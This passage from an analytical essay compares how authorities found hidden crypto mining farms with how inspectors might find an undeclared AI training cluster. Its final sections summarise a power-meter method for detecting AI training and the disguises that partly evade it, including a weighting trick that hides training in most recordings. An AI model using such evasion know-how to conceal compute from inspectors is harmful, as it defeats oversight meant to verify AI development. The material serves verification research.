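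The city's police chief claimed that the 7,000 machines could have used up to 4% of the country's electricity. At 3.3 kilowatts each, they would draw 23 megawatts, which is 0.03% of Iran's record demand in 2025, about 70,000 megawatts. Demand in 2021 can't have been low enough to make the claim true. Four percent of 70,000 megawatts is 2,800 megawatts, or 400 kilowatts per machine, about 120 times what an ordinary machine draws. That total is also more than the 2,000 megawatts that officials attributed to all mining in Iran at the time, including 321 megawatts at licensed sites.

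The police chief's other numbers are doubtful too. IranWire quotes him saying that officers found 3,000 more machines in the capital within 48 hours. With the factory's machines, that makes 10,000, which is more than the electricity company counted in five months.

The miners were still fitting out the factory when police caught them. The seizure shows that somebody tried to build a 23-megawatt farm in a capital city, but not that a farm of that size could run there unnoticed. It also isn't good evidence that electricity monitoring can find farms, since most of the machines may never have drawn power. Neither account explains how the police found the factory.

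### Farms of several megawatts

A long-running Thai farm was almost exactly the size of Scher and Thiergart's 6-megawatt AI site. In July 2026 investigators seized about 1,900 machines, mainly from two warehouses in Samut Sakhon, near Bangkok. Thai Examiner's *Electricity firm lost 280 million baht in stolen power to organised crime* (2026) reports that the farm had run for more than a year on electricity taken from a 22-kilovolt line before it reached the meters.

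The machines would draw 6.3 megawatts, or 55 million kilowatt-hours a year. The authorities put the theft at more than 280 million baht, which implies a price of 5.1 baht per kilowatt-hour if the farm ran for one year and 4.1 baht if it ran for 15 months. Both prices are believable, so the number of machines, the loss and the duration are unusually consistent. Engineers at the provincial electricity company eventually noticed the warehouses' unusual consumption. The farm mined for more than a year even though its load was about 20 times the 300-kilowatt threshold calculated earlier for an example substation.

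Russian authorities have reported a larger seizure, of more than 10,000 machines in and around the Urals city of Nizhny Tagil. At 3.3 kilowatts each, they would use 33 megawatts. The regional grid company described one farm on a former industrial site, according to Kommersant's *В Нижнем Тагиле ликвидировали майнинговую ферму, нанесшую ущерб на 1 млрд рублей*. The farm's owners had a supply contract with a smaller grid company, which didn't check how much power they used. They split the connection among several legal entities, tampered with the meters and drew twice the permitted amount.

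According to the interior ministry, cited in Ultramining's *Illegal Bitcoin Mining Farms Uncovered in Russia’s Urals* (2026), police collected the machines at several locations in Nizhny Tagil and nearby Kushva. Kommersant also mentions an earlier case of four farms in the same region, with the same 16 million rouble loss as in the ministry's account. If those four farms held the 10,000 machines, each farm averaged 2,500 machines and about 8 megawatts.

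Estimates of the damage differ even more. The grid company puts it at about 1 billion roubles, Komsomolskaya Pravda's *На Среднем Урале ликвидировали одну из крупнейших в стране майнинговых ферм* at almost 800 million, and the ministry at 16 million. At 3.6 roubles per kilowatt-hour, the price implied by a Krasnoyarsk case below, 1 billion roubles would buy nearly a year of electricity at 33 megawatts, almost 800 million would buy nine months, and 16 million would buy less than six days. The ministry's figure probably covers only part of the theft. The farm may also have run for longer than a year, since the meters recorded some of its consumption.

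In Kazakhstan, the reported total combines farms that inspectors discovered with farms that reduced their own use, which makes the discovered farms look larger than they were. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining* reports that a three-day operation in February 2022 stopped 34 illegal sites and cut 202 megawatts, or 6 megawatts per site. Azernews gives the same power but only 13 farms, which would be 15.5 megawatts each. Its regional breakdown attributes 135 megawatts to "self-restrictions" in two regions. The remaining finds add up to 67.7 megawatts, an average of about 2 megawatts for 34 sites or 5.2 for 13.

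Two other Kazakh farms ran for about two years each. One, in Astana, was run by three people and disguised as an engine workshop. Officers seized 1,257 pieces of mining equipment there, according to Orda.kz's *Three Astana Residents Fined for Illegal Cryptocurrency Mining Operation*. If all of them were mining machines, the farm drew 4.1 megawatts. But the authorities valued the mined currency at just over 143 million tenge (roughly $300,000), or about $10 per machine per month. Either many machines stood idle or investigators traced only a small part of the income.

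In East Kazakhstan, power companies secretly supplied several farms with electricity meant for homes and public buildings. Orda.kz's *Authorities Uncover KZT 9 Billion Illegal Power Supply Scheme to Mining Farms* gives the amount as more than 50 megawatt-hours, which must be a mistake for 50 megawatts, since a single mining machine uses 58 megawatt-hours in two years. Fifty megawatts would run about 15,000 machines, more than in the Urals case, though both cases involved more than one site.

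One record find may not have been a mining farm. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, announced the seizure of almost 5,000 computers from a former warehouse in Vinnytsia and called it the country's largest underground crypto farm. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s largest illegal mining facility may have been a FIFA bot farm* reports that journalists disputed this and suspected that the computers were automatically playing a football video game. The SBU's estimate of the electricity loss, 5 to 7 million hryvnias a month (about $186,000 to $260,000), supports their doubt. If 5,000 machines drew 3.3 kilowatts each, they would use 11.9 million kilowatt-hours a month, which would match the estimated loss only if electricity were priced at about 2 US cents per kilowatt-hour. At 10 cents, each computer would have drawn between 0.5 and 0.7 kilowatts, including any cooling.

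### The finds on one scale

The table includes averages as well as single farms. Power figures come from the source where it gives them, and are otherwise calculated at 3.3 kilowatts per machine. One H100-equivalent draws about 1 kilowatt, so each figure in kilowatts is also roughly the number of H100-equivalents that power could run, not counting power for cooling.

| Find | Machines | Kilowatts, or H100-equivalents | Running time before discovery |
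|---|---|---|---|
| Tashkent region, one farm | 8 | 8 × 3.3 = 26 | Unknown |
| Tehran province, average of 104 | 14 | 3,359 / 104 = 32 | Unknown |
| Iranian homes, average of 14 | 16 | 227 / 14 × 3.3 = 54 | Unknown |
| Johor, average of four premises | 18 | 71 / 4 × 3.3 = 59 | About a month |
| Pathum Thani, one farm | 18 | 18 × 3.3 = 59 | Over two years |
| Dagestan, average of 52 | 18 | 958 / 52 × 3.3 = 61 | Unknown |
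| Malaysia, average of 3,049 raids | 25 | 75,578 / 3,049 × 3.3 = 82 | Unknown |
| Iran, average of 5,380 | 40 | 216,758 / 5,380 × 3.3 = 133 | Unknown |
| Iran, average of 1,620 | about 47 | 250,000 / 1,620 = 154 | Unknown |
| Ingushetia, one farm | 99 | 300 (reported) | About three years |
| Krasnoyarsk, one farm | 150 | 150 × 3.3 = 495 | Half a year or more |
| Satu Mare, one farm | 407 | 407 × 3.3 = 1,343 | About nine months |
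| Astana, one farm | up to 1,257 | 1,257 × 3.3 = 4,148 | About two years |
| Samut Sakhon, two warehouses | 1,900 | 1,900 × 3.3 = 6,270 | Over a year |
| Tehran factory | 7,000 | 7,000 × 3.3 = 23,100 | Still being fitted out |
| Nizhny Tagil, one or more sites | 10,000 | 10,000 × 3.3 = 33,000 | Perhaps a year |

Multiplying the number of machines by a standard power figure can give a badly wrong estimate when the machines are old or unusual. In Kuching, the capital of Sarawak, the utility found over 1,200 machines in an empty factory and estimated the loss at 300,000 ringgit a month, according to SoyaCincau. By the standard figure, the farm would have drawn 4 megawatts. But the estimated loss was only 250 ringgit per machine, compared with 800 in Terengganu. At 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, that implies the whole farm drew about 0.9 megawatts.

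The Kuching machines were probably old or small models, since officials valued them at about 1,450 ringgit each, compared with 5,000 for the Terengganu machines. The utility may also estimate losses at a flat rate per machine rather than measure each farm, since the alleged loss in its earlier case of 120 machines was also exactly 250 ringgit per machine.

There is little sign from the running times that larger farms are found sooner. The farm in Pathum Thani, north of Bangkok, had as many machines as an average house in the Johor case but ran at least 24 times as long. Its operators hid it behind soundproofed walls on the third floor of an apparently abandoned building. Thai Examiner's *Bitcoin mining soundproofed room found in Pathum Thani derelict building by police* (2026) reports that the monthly electricity bill was 35.62 baht, about a dollar. A bill that low is normal for an empty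 building, which may be why nobody became suspicious for more than two years.

### Why the smallest find is not the smallest detectable farm

The smallest single farm in the table is the 26-kilowatt, eight-machine farm in the Tashkent region described in Kun.uz's *Illegal crypto mining farm causes over 1 billion UZS in damages*. Uzbek investigators may have missed many others of that size, so this case doesn't show that they can reliably detect such farms. Jiangsu's traffic scan found even smaller operations, at 2.4 kilowatts per address, but it too may have missed many others like them.

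Accidents sometimes expose small farms. In Russia's Astrakhan region, firefighters put out a substation fire, probably caused by a short circuit, and power engineers then found burnt mining machines and a 250-kilowatt transformer that bypassed the meter. Caucasian Knot's *Large mining farm found in Astrakhan region* puts the stolen electricity at about 985,000 kilowatt-hours, which would take 164 days to draw even at the transformer's full capacity.

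Other finds depended on clues unrelated to the farm's size. A tip from a member of the public exposed the Kuching farm. In Satu Mare, Romania, tax inspectors noticed a lot of activity in an abandoned building with no declared business, according to Antena 3's *Fermă ilegală de criptomonede, găsită într-o clădire părăsită*. The recorded electricity use was worth about 7 million lei over nine months. For the farm's 407 machines, that works out to 0.8 lei per kilowatt-hour, which is a normal price. The article doesn't mention electricity theft, so an energy balance might never have revealed this farm.

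Meanwhile, much larger thefts went on for years. In Ingushetia, in southern Russia, a livestock farmer secretly replaced a 100-kilovolt-ampere transformer with one four times as powerful and ran 99 machines. Ultramining's *Ingushetia Farmers Caught Stealing 8 MWh for Crypto Mining* reports that he used over 300 kilowatts and stole more than 8 million kilowatt-hours. Using that much energy at 300 kilowatts would take about three years. The farm was more than ten times as large as the one in the Tashkent region.

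At least one 6-megawatt farm, in Samut Sakhon, stole its electricity for a year without being discovered. We can't tell from this one case whether half of such farms would go undiscovered for that long, or only one in a hundred.

### How the chance of discovery might rise with size

A simple model explains how searchers can find tiny farms while missing most farms of that size. Suppose that every farm runs a fixed risk from events such as fires and disputes with landlords, and an additional risk that grows in proportion to its power. Then:

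chance of discovery within t years = 1 − e^(−(a + b × P) × t)

Here P is the farm's power in kilowatts, a is the fixed risk per year, b is the additional risk per kilowatt per year, and e is about 2.718. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.0005, chosen only for illustration, searchers would find 3% of 20-kilowatt farms within a year, 11% of 200-kilowatt farms, 64% of 2-megawatt farms and 95% of 6-megawatt farms.

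Suppose a country has 10,000 farms of 20 kilowatts and 100 farms of 2 megawatts. In the first year, searchers would find about 296 of the small farms and 64 of the large ones. The smallest farm found would be 20 kilowatts, but a farm would have to be about 1.3 megawatts to have a 50% chance of being found within a year, and 4.6 megawatts to have a 90% chance. The farms found would average 372 kilowatts, compared with 40 kilowatts for all farms. If large farms really are easier to find, the averages in the table overstate the size of a typical hidden farm.

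The real relationship is unlikely to be this smooth. The chance of being found should jump when a farm becomes large enough to cross an energy-balance threshold or need a new transformer. Its surroundings also matter. In September 2026 Mexican police found 300 graphics cards in the mountains of Puebla, according to The Insider's *Мексиканские картели начали строить майнинговые фермы*. At an assumed 250 watts per card, they drew about 75 kilowatts. That was far more than the small settlements nearby needed, and residents said the hum carried for a kilometre. The same load would hardly be noticeable in an industrial district.

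To measure the relationship, researchers would need each farm's power, start date, date of discovery and cause of discovery. *The organizer of the mining farm "cheated" electricity for UAH 2.3 million*, from the Prosecutor General's Office of Ukraine, comes close to providing this for one farm. It records 90 kilowatts of equipment in a workshop rented from October 2024 to June 2025, and a theft of 365,000 kilowatt-hours. At full power, the equipment would use that much electricity in 169 days, somewhat less than the rental period. The farm may have started small, so researchers would also want to know how its power changed.

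Calculating a farm's start date from the energy it stole can give the wrong date. In the Krasnoyarsk case, the utility reported 150 units and a theft of 5,000 megawatt-hours over about half a year, according to Vesti.ru's *Ущерб от работы нелегальной криптофермы под Красноярском превысил 18 млн рублей*. To use that much energy in that time, each unit would have had to draw 7.6 kilowatts. At 3.3 kilowatts per unit, the theft would have taken 14 months. A mining pool's payment records could date the start more reliably, if investigators could get them.

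Researchers would also need to estimate how many farms of each size nobody found. They could compare two separate searches of the same area:

estimated total = farms found by search A × farms found by search B / farms found by both

If electricity records revealed 60 farms, traffic scans revealed 50, and 20 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 150. The electricity search would then have found 40% of them. Repeating this for small, medium and large farms would show how the detection rate changes with size. The method assumes that a farm on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Careless miners might be more likely to appear on both, which would make the true total higher than 150.

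## Why did so many farms keep running?

A farm can survive a search because nobody notices it, people mistake it for an ordinary factory or data centre, or officials know what it is and leave it alone. More meters and better traffic records would expose some unnoticed farms, but they would not help when officials already have the readings and ignore them.

### Farms that nobody noticed

Forkast's *Beijing banned crypto mining, so China miners went underground* describes how a Chinese miner, under the pseudonym Lee, avoided the ban. When it came, he moved his own machines out of large farms, and in 2022 he still had more than 20 running in five rural locations. He said individual miners like him put only a few machines in each house to limit its power consumption, and he used a virtual private network to hide where they were. He thought it "very unlikely" that he would lose all of them.

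With four machines, each of Lee's sites would draw about 13 kilowatts. Even one machine can more than quadruple a home's monthly electricity use, so a power company that compared each home's current use with its past use would probably have found him. He was counting on nobody in the countryside making that comparison.

Mining pools also helped miners stay hidden. BTC.com announced in October 2021 that it was withdrawing from mainland China, but one of its managers later told Forkast that the pool gave miners access wherever they were and didn't ask them to identify themselves. An official at a foreign mining company said some pools developed encrypted proxies for their users.

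Morris (2022), in *Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China*, reports that some Chinese miners used off-grid electricity to avoid alerting the authorities. Such a farm leaves the power company with no unexplained loss or customer load profile to examine, although it still gives off heat and noise.

### Farms mistaken for something else

Lee said that other miners worked inside factories, such as metal-processing plants, and bought their surplus electricity. The factories' own heavy electricity use would make the mining machines hard to notice, as in the Iranian factories that Shakoor describes.

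Miners in Iran hid their machines in places ranging from homes to mosques, Fortune reported in 2021. The deputy energy minister said some farms were in schools and mosques that received free electricity (CoinDesk, 2021). Free electricity removes one of the usual checks, because nobody has to pay an unexpectedly large bill. But a farm in a school should be easy to spot at night and during the holidays, if the utility reads the meter and inspectors are willing to go in.

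A data centre disguises a mine better than a school or factory does. Like a mine, it draws steady power day and night, needs cooling and has a permanent internet connection, so electricity use, heat and noise do little to distinguish the two. Traffic to a known mining pool could still reveal the mine.

The Chinese city of Fuzhou, in Jiangxi province, had a very large mine disguised in this way. TechNode's *Corrupt Chinese official case offers clues on the country's crypto mining ban* (2021) traces it to a $1.69 billion deal in 2017 for a "supercomputer computing service center". The city's Communist Party chief, Xiao Yi, had led a delegation to Germany to arrange the deal.

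### Farms that officials protected

Xiao knew the centre was a mining farm. Broersma's *China Ex-Official Publicly Shamed Over Crypto Corruption* summarises a Chinese state television report on the case. From 2017 to 2020 the company ran 160,000 mining machines, which used 10% of the city's electricity. Xiao had government departments fabricate statistics and move the company's electricity use into other categories. He also told the company to "put up a performance" when other officials inspected it.

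The figures are plausible. At 25 to 50 kilowatt-hours a day each, as in the Zhenjiang case, 160,000 machines would draw 170 to 330 megawatts. A tenth of the electricity used by Fuzhou's roughly 3.6 million people would be about 220 megawatts, if they used as much as the average person in China. That much power is more than enough for the 100,000 H100 chips in Scher and Thiergart's example. The power company could hardly have missed a load that large.

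A court in Hangzhou sentenced Xiao to life in prison in 2023. Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023) reports that he had taken more than 125 million yuan in bribes and illegally helped cryptocurrency miners. Some of the bribes concerned construction contracts and promotions rather than mining.

Thai investigators have accused utility managers of protecting farms. Thairath's *DSI Cracks Down on Illegal Bitcoin Mining Network Linked to Grey Chinese* (2026) describes evidence against four officials of the provincial electricity company, one of them retired. They allegedly found warehouses for a mining network, arranged its transformers and monitored its electrical load in return for monthly bribes of 100,000 to about 400,000 baht. The company suspended the officials involved when the accusations became public in January 2026, while investigations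 continued.

The bribes would have been small compared with the value of the electricity. Investigators seized 3,642 machines, which would use about 8.7 million kilowatt-hours a month. At the 4.1 to 5.1 baht per kilowatt-hour implied by the Samut Sakhon case, that electricity was worth 35 to 44 million baht. Even if all four officials received 400,000 baht each a month, the bribes would have been less than 5% of that.

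Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), said a syndicate offered utility employees between 3,000 and 300,000 ringgit to take no action and to leak information about operations. A farm like the one in Johor would earn the smaller amount in a day and the larger in three or four months. TNB's chief executive said in Malay Mail (2022) that no employee had accepted and that staff had reported the offers. Their reports led to a joint operation with the anti-corruption commission.

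That operation also shows that investigators may have good reason to leave a farm running. It lasted more than two years, and the raids closed only 20 of the syndicate's 998 premises. The commission's chief executive said it needed time to build a case against the leaders as well as the workers. A treaty inspector might similarly wait to expose one site in the hope of finding others, but the cluster there would keep computing in the meantime.

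Kazakhstan's financial monitoring agency named the owners of some farms only after they had lost political favour. In March 2022 it announced that 106 mining operations had closed, 55 voluntarily, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kazakh authorities criticise ex-president Nazarbayev's brother over involvement in cryptomining*. The agency linked some of the voluntary closures to Bolat Nazarbayev, the former president's brother, but did not directly accuse him of illegal mining. Two days earlier, the authorities had arrested his nephew as the new president reduced the family's influence. The timing suggests that well-connected miners had some protection before then, though the government also had a political motive for naming them.

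### Who owns Iran's hidden farms?

Critics of the Iranian government believe that the Revolutionary Guards, a powerful branch of the armed forces with large business interests, run or protect much of the country's illegal mining. Officials tend to blame households and private businesses, though they don't deny that large farms exist. *Power outages rekindle controversies over Bitcoin mining in Iran* (Sinaiee, 2024) quotes the energy minister as saying that the authorities had found both large organised operations and household ones.

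Thousands of separate farms could get enough electricity to run and cool the estimated 700,000 machines, though an activist in the mining sector, disputing the official account, told IranWire that ordinary people and even private companies could not. bne IntelliNews' *Iran imposes ban on promoting and training cryptomining* reports that 265,433 devices were seized from 9,261 farms, or about 29 per farm. At that size, 700,000 machines would fill about 24,000 farms, each drawing 95 kilowatts. An ordinary home connection can't supply that much, but a workshop, a large agricultural connection or an illegal tap could.

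This doesn't disprove the critics' claim either. The seizure figures include only farms that inspectors could enter, so they would leave out any that the Guards protected.

The Guards have an opportunity to mine cheaply. IranWire reports that the 2025 budget bill exempted mosques, the Guards' bases and many centres of the Basij militia from electricity charges. According to CoinDesk, the journalist Ehsan Norouzi argued in 2019 that the Guards' network of religious schools and mosques might be mining on free power. Free electricity is a motive, but it doesn't show that any particular base contains mining machines.

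The best-known example, a 175-megawatt mine in Rafsanjan, in the south-east, is weaker than it first appears because the state knew about the mine and could switch it off. Activists and journalists alleged that "a military entity" and Chinese investors had set it up, and its owners may well have had powerful friends. But TRT World's *Why is Bitcoin being blamed for power outages across Iran?* describes the mine as licensed, and Tavanir temporarily closed it in January 2021.

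The most serious accusation is that the Revolutionary Guards used armed force in 2021 to stop the energy ministry from closing an illegal mine. The Middle East Forum, an American think tank hostile to Iran's government, makes this claim in *How Iran's Cryptocurrency Gamble Empowers the Revolutionary Guards and Drains the State*. It also claims that the energy ministry asked the intelligence ministry for help and got no answer. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, has published a long account of government-linked mining, which ChainCatcher reprinted. Both groups have political reasons to believe accusations against the government, so their claims need independent confirmation.

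Miners and other analysts suspect that the government exaggerates illegal mining to excuse power cuts. Sexton and Brett (2021) blame the cuts on underinvestment and mismanagement in the energy sector. If the government is exaggerating, fewer farms escaped the searches than Tavanir's estimates suggest. Some protected farms probably exist in Iran, but there isn't enough evidence to estimate their share of the hidden machines. Tavanir could help by publishing meter readings for the sites that receive free electricity.

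### Why the penalties did not stop miners

Cheap electricity makes mining in Iran very profitable, though less so than some reports claim. At 0.85 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to mine one bitcoin would cost about $14,000, or about a seventh of the coin's price. In October 2025 the network ran at about 1,030 exahashes per second and issued about 450 bitcoins a day, so each coin took about 1.6 million kilowatt-hours, assuming machines that use 30 watts per trillion hashes a second. Coinlive's *Iran's Crypto Mining Crackdown Exposes A Nation Trapped Between Profit And Power* puts the cost at as little as $1,300 when the coin sold for over $100,000, which is too low an estimate.

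A miner can compare a year's profit with:

expected penalty per year = yearly chance of seizure × (value of the machine + fines)

The Johor machines each earned at least $280 a month, or $3,360 a year. In Iran, a 3.3-kilowatt machine would use about $250 of subsidised electricity a year, so the same earnings would leave roughly $3,100 before rent and other costs.

If inspectors find the machine, the owner loses it and pays fines. Bernama's *Three Men Arrested for Stealing Electricity for Bitcoin Mining* (2025) reports a value of 217,500 ringgit for 87 machines in another Johor case, about $620 each. In 2019 Iranian fines were $2,000 to $5,000 per machine, several times its retail price, according to CoinDesk (2019). There was also a fine for the electricity, often four times its annual cost, and that fine would be about $1,000 here. The lost machine and the two fines would then total at most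 about $6,600.

Tavanir's March 2025 estimate implies a 3.6% yearly chance of seizure, which makes the expected penalty $240 a year. The hash-rate map implies a 28% chance, which raises the expected penalty to about $1,850, still well below the profit. For the expected penalty to match the profit, the chance of seizure would have to reach 47%, or the total penalty would have to reach $86,000 per machine at a 3.6% chance. These figures combine prices and fines from different years, but the gap is too wide for that to change the conclusion.

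Higher fines alone would therefore have had little effect. CoinGeek's *Iran tightens penalties for illegal block reward miners* describes a plan to raise them three- to fivefold, but even five times $5,000 is far less than $86,000. Getting a licence is also unattractive because licensed miners pay more for electricity and must sell their coins to the central bank, as Ynet's *The black market drain* explains. In June 2022 Iran cut power to 118 licensed farms while illegal ones kept running, according to Blockworks.

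The bill before Iran's parliament in December 2026 may deter factory owners more than other miners. A factory, agricultural business or shop caught a second time would lose its operating licence for six months, and could lose it permanently for further offences, according to HeadTopics' *تصویب مجازاتهای سنگین حبس و جریمه برای استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارز*. An owner who didn't know about the mining would escape these penalties. Repeat offenders could also go to prison for six months to two years. Farms without a legal connection would be presumed to have used electricity for at least a year unless evidence showed otherwise, so inspectors would no longer have to prove when the theft began.

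Malaysian courts have sometimes imposed small fines. A man who bypassed a meter to mine bitcoin had to pay 20,000 ringgit, according to the Energy Commission's *Individual Found Guilty of Electricity Theft for Bitcoin Mining Activities Fined RM20,000.00* (2022). At the Terengganu case's rate of 800 ringgit per machine per month, a farm of 25 machines uses stolen electricity worth the same amount in a month.

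Miners can also recover some of their investment by selling their machines, and they risk less by continuing when machines are easy to resell or replace. In 2022 the Chinese repair company Meta-Luban told Forkast that it handled about 20,000 machines a month, mostly for use abroad, and that miners moving to Central Asia preferred second-hand ones.

Confiscation would cost the owner of an AI cluster much more than it costs a miner. The Johor machines were worth about $190 per kilowatt, while an H100, at an assumed price of $25,000, costs more than a hundred times as much per kilowatt. The risk of losing the hardware could deter a private company, but a government running a secret cluster would not be afraid of its own police.

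### When the state itself is hiding the site

Bhutan's government mined bitcoin for years without telling the public. Kitco News' *Tiny Bhutan may already be a massive Bitcoin whale* (2023) reports that the mining began as early as 2017 and that the government confirmed it to Forbes in April 2023. ForkLog's *Forbes reveals the locations of Bhutan's bitcoin farms* says the project remained secret for four years. It came to light because two cryptocurrency lenders, BlockFi and Celsius, went bankrupt and Bhutan's sovereign wealth fund turned out to be one of their clients.

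Forbes later identified what appeared to be four undisclosed mines in Bhutan. Its journalists used satellite images and sources who knew about the country's cryptocurrency investments, according to Business Insider's *Remote mountain Kingdom of Bhutan is operating secret, state-owned Bitcoin mining facilities* (2023). The Kashmir Monitor's *Bhutan runs secret state-owned bitcoin mining facilities in remote mountainous region* describes images of long rectangular buildings and cooling equipment among forests and mountains, with power lines running to the sites from hydroelectric plants.

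The journalists found Bhutan's mining farms without needing access to the country's meters or internet records, which is encouraging for a foreign inspector. But they already knew which country to search, and informants helped them. Bhutan also had no treaty to violate, so it had less reason to disguise the buildings than a government hiding an AI cluster would.

Malaysia and Iran can search their own territory in ways that a foreign inspector can't. Their utilities own the meters, and their police can enter buildings. A government looking for a private company's undeclared AI cluster at home would have similar powers, if its officials were honest. A foreign inspector looking for a cluster that the host government protects would need that government's permission to use the same methods. Without it, the inspector would have to rely on spies, satellites and financial records.

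Fuzhou is the closest precedent for a search where the host is uncooperative. China's central government had legal authority over the city, yet the mine ran for about three years under the local party chief's protection. A foreign inspector would have less authority, and the right to visit suspicious sites might not be enough if the host could falsify the electricity records and rehearse each visit.

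## Which of these clues would an AI cluster give off?

An inspector looking for a hidden AI cluster could try every method that utilities and police have used to find mining farms. Some would work better on AI chips than on mining machines, and others would probably fail, partly because AI chips cost much more.

### Stolen or misused power

Miners steal electricity because they spend so much on it. Power makes up almost all of a mine's operating costs, according to *Crypto mines are turning into AI factories* (Smolaks, 2025).

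IREN, a company moving from bitcoin mining to AI, has bought hardware for both, so its orders allow a fair comparison of prices. In August 2024 it agreed to buy 39,000 new mining machines for $226 million, or about $5,800 each, according to TheEnergyMag's *Iris Energy Expands 10.5 EH/s Bitcoin Hashrate with S21XP* (2024). A slightly older model from the same manufacturer draws 3.6 kilowatts, calculated from the specifications in bitbank's *Iris Energy、次世代T21ビットコイン・マイナーを取得*. If the newer model draws about the same, the price was about $1,600 per kilowatt.

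AI hardware cost the company more than ten times as much. Converge Digest (2025) reports that IREN would spend about $5.8 billion on Nvidia chips and supporting equipment for halls with 200 megawatts of computing load, or $29,000 per kilowatt. An earlier order cost about $18,000 per kilowatt. TheEnergyMag's *IREN Doubles GPU Fleet With $193M Blackwell Purchase to Accelerate AI Pivot* (2025) gives a price of $193 million for 4,200 chips, or $46,000 each. They were going to a site with room for up to 20,000 such chips in 50 megawatts, or about 2.5 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, uses $26,000 per kilowatt for servers and networking.

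To compare these prices with the cost of electricity, we need to spread them over the hardware's life. Epoch AI does this by multiplying the purchase price by 0.24, which covers wear and the cost of capital. It assumes an electricity price of 8.34 US cents per kilowatt-hour, servers that run at 71% of capacity on average, and another 14% of power for cooling and other overheads. The table applies the same factor and electricity price to a mining machine that runs continuously with no overheads.

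| Cost per kilowatt | New mining machine | AI server |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $1,600 | $26,000 |
| Hardware, per year | $384 | $6,240 |
| Electricity, per year | $731 | $591 |
| Electricity as a share of these yearly costs | 66% | 9% |

If we also include the building, staff and taxes in Epoch AI's model, electricity falls to about 7% of an AI data centre's yearly cost.

A miner who steals all his power therefore avoids about two-thirds of his main costs. The owner of an AI cluster would risk $26,000 of hardware to save $591 a year, so it makes much more sense for him to pay for his power.

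The owner might still tamper with the meter to hide how much electricity he uses. At Epoch AI's price, electricity for a 6-megawatt cluster running at full power would cost about $4.4 million a year, and a bill that large could look odd for a supposed warehouse. But that much unbilled power would leave a large gap in the utility's energy balance. He could avoid both problems by generating his own power or, as in Fuzhou, by having officials falsify the records.

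### Consumption over hours and days

A mining farm in a house or shop stands out because it draws the same power day and night. A cluster that trains AI models continuously would also draw nearly constant power over hours and days, and its load might be even steadier than a large legal mine's.

*High Resolution Modeling and Analysis of Cryptocurrency Mining's Impact on Power Grids* (Menati, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) measured how closely the cutbacks at Texas mines followed the electricity price. During two weeks of peak summer demand in 2022, the correlation between price and mining load was −0.52. Over the full period from January 2021 to October 2022, it was close to zero, so the mines seem to have cut back mainly when power was scarce.

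The owner of an AI cluster has little reason to do the same. By Epoch AI's figures, each kilowatt of AI hardware costs about 97 cents an hour to own and run, and only about 7 cents of that is electricity. If the computing is worth at least what it costs, the electricity price would have to rise about fourteenfold before switching off saved money.

A cluster used for inference, which means answering users' questions, may have a less steady load because the load depends on when people use it. Either kind of cluster would look strange on a shop's electricity account but not on a data centre's.

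### The rhythm of training

Training and mining differ in how their power draw changes from second to second. Mining machines make their guesses independently of one another. In synchronous training, thousands of AI chips each process part of the data, then exchange results before any of them starts the next step. The chips draw more power while they calculate than while they communicate, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

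*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a way to detect this rhythm with a power meter on a data centre's supply. The method assumes that an inspector owns the meter and that the operator has declared that the site is running inference. In the paper's model, inference has no comparable rhythm because requests keep joining and leaving the queue.

The main difficulty is that the rhythm of training drifts. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole cluster for anything from seconds to hours. A test for a signal at one fixed frequency soon loses it.

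Kimpson and colleagues instead follow the rhythm as it moves, with a technique that engineers developed for sonar. They divide a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds. For each slice, they measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, and calculate:

contrast = ln(strength at one frequency / median strength in that slice)

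A computer then looks for the path through the slices with the highest score:

score = (sum of contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps moved) / number of slices

The subtraction penalises paths that jump between frequencies. If a training rhythm were 20 times as strong as the median in every slice, each contrast would be about 3, and a path that moved ten frequency steps would score (36 × 3 − 10) / 36, or about 2.7. The best path in one of the simulated inference recordings scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91, which was set so that 1% of recordings without a main training run would exceed it.

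At that false-alarm rate, the method detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators didn't try to hide them. It found every run whose rhythm drifted moderately and 96% of those with the largest drift. A fixed-frequency test found 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. The smart meters that utilities use to find mining farms are far too slow, because a 15-minute reading would average about 900 training steps into one number.

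### When the operator tries to hide the rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways for an operator to disguise training by changing its schedule or mixing it with other work. Most failed, and in 43 of the 46 settings tested, the detection method still identified training in at least 95% of the five-minute recordings.

Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid training in a large share of recordings. The strongest version hid it in 73% of them without slowing the chips down, but it made learning less efficient. In small experiments, training with the two forms of this disguise took 93% and 267% more computing to reach the same result. At the lower figure, a cluster of 5,000 chips would do the useful work of about 2,600.

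An inspector can also watch for longer than five minutes. A false-alarm rate of 1% per recording would produce about three false alarms a day at every honest site, so it isn't practical to act on each alarm. Kimpson and colleagues combine the recordings instead. For each one, they find p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated honest recordings that scored at least as high, and calculate:

weight = 1 / (2 × √p)

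They multiply the weights together and raise the alarm when the product passes 1,000. A recording that scores higher than all 5,000 honest ones has a weight of about 35, so two of those are enough, and an undisguised run could trigger the alarm within ten minutes. A recording in the middle of the honest range has a weight of 0.7, so it lowers the product.

Against the strongest disguise, this test caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per site. Watching longer would add little, because the evidence did not grow over time in 25 of the 200 simulated runs. An operator whose AI training happened to suit the disguise could probably evade this test indefinitely if they accepted the loss of efficiency.

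### Simulated data and known sites

These results come from simulated power data, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training from earlier work based on published measurements, but they designed the inference model themselves and haven't checked it against real readings. If real inference is more regular than they assume, honest sites will cause more false alarms. They also measured the efficiency losses on a model that is tiny by current standards, with 30 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

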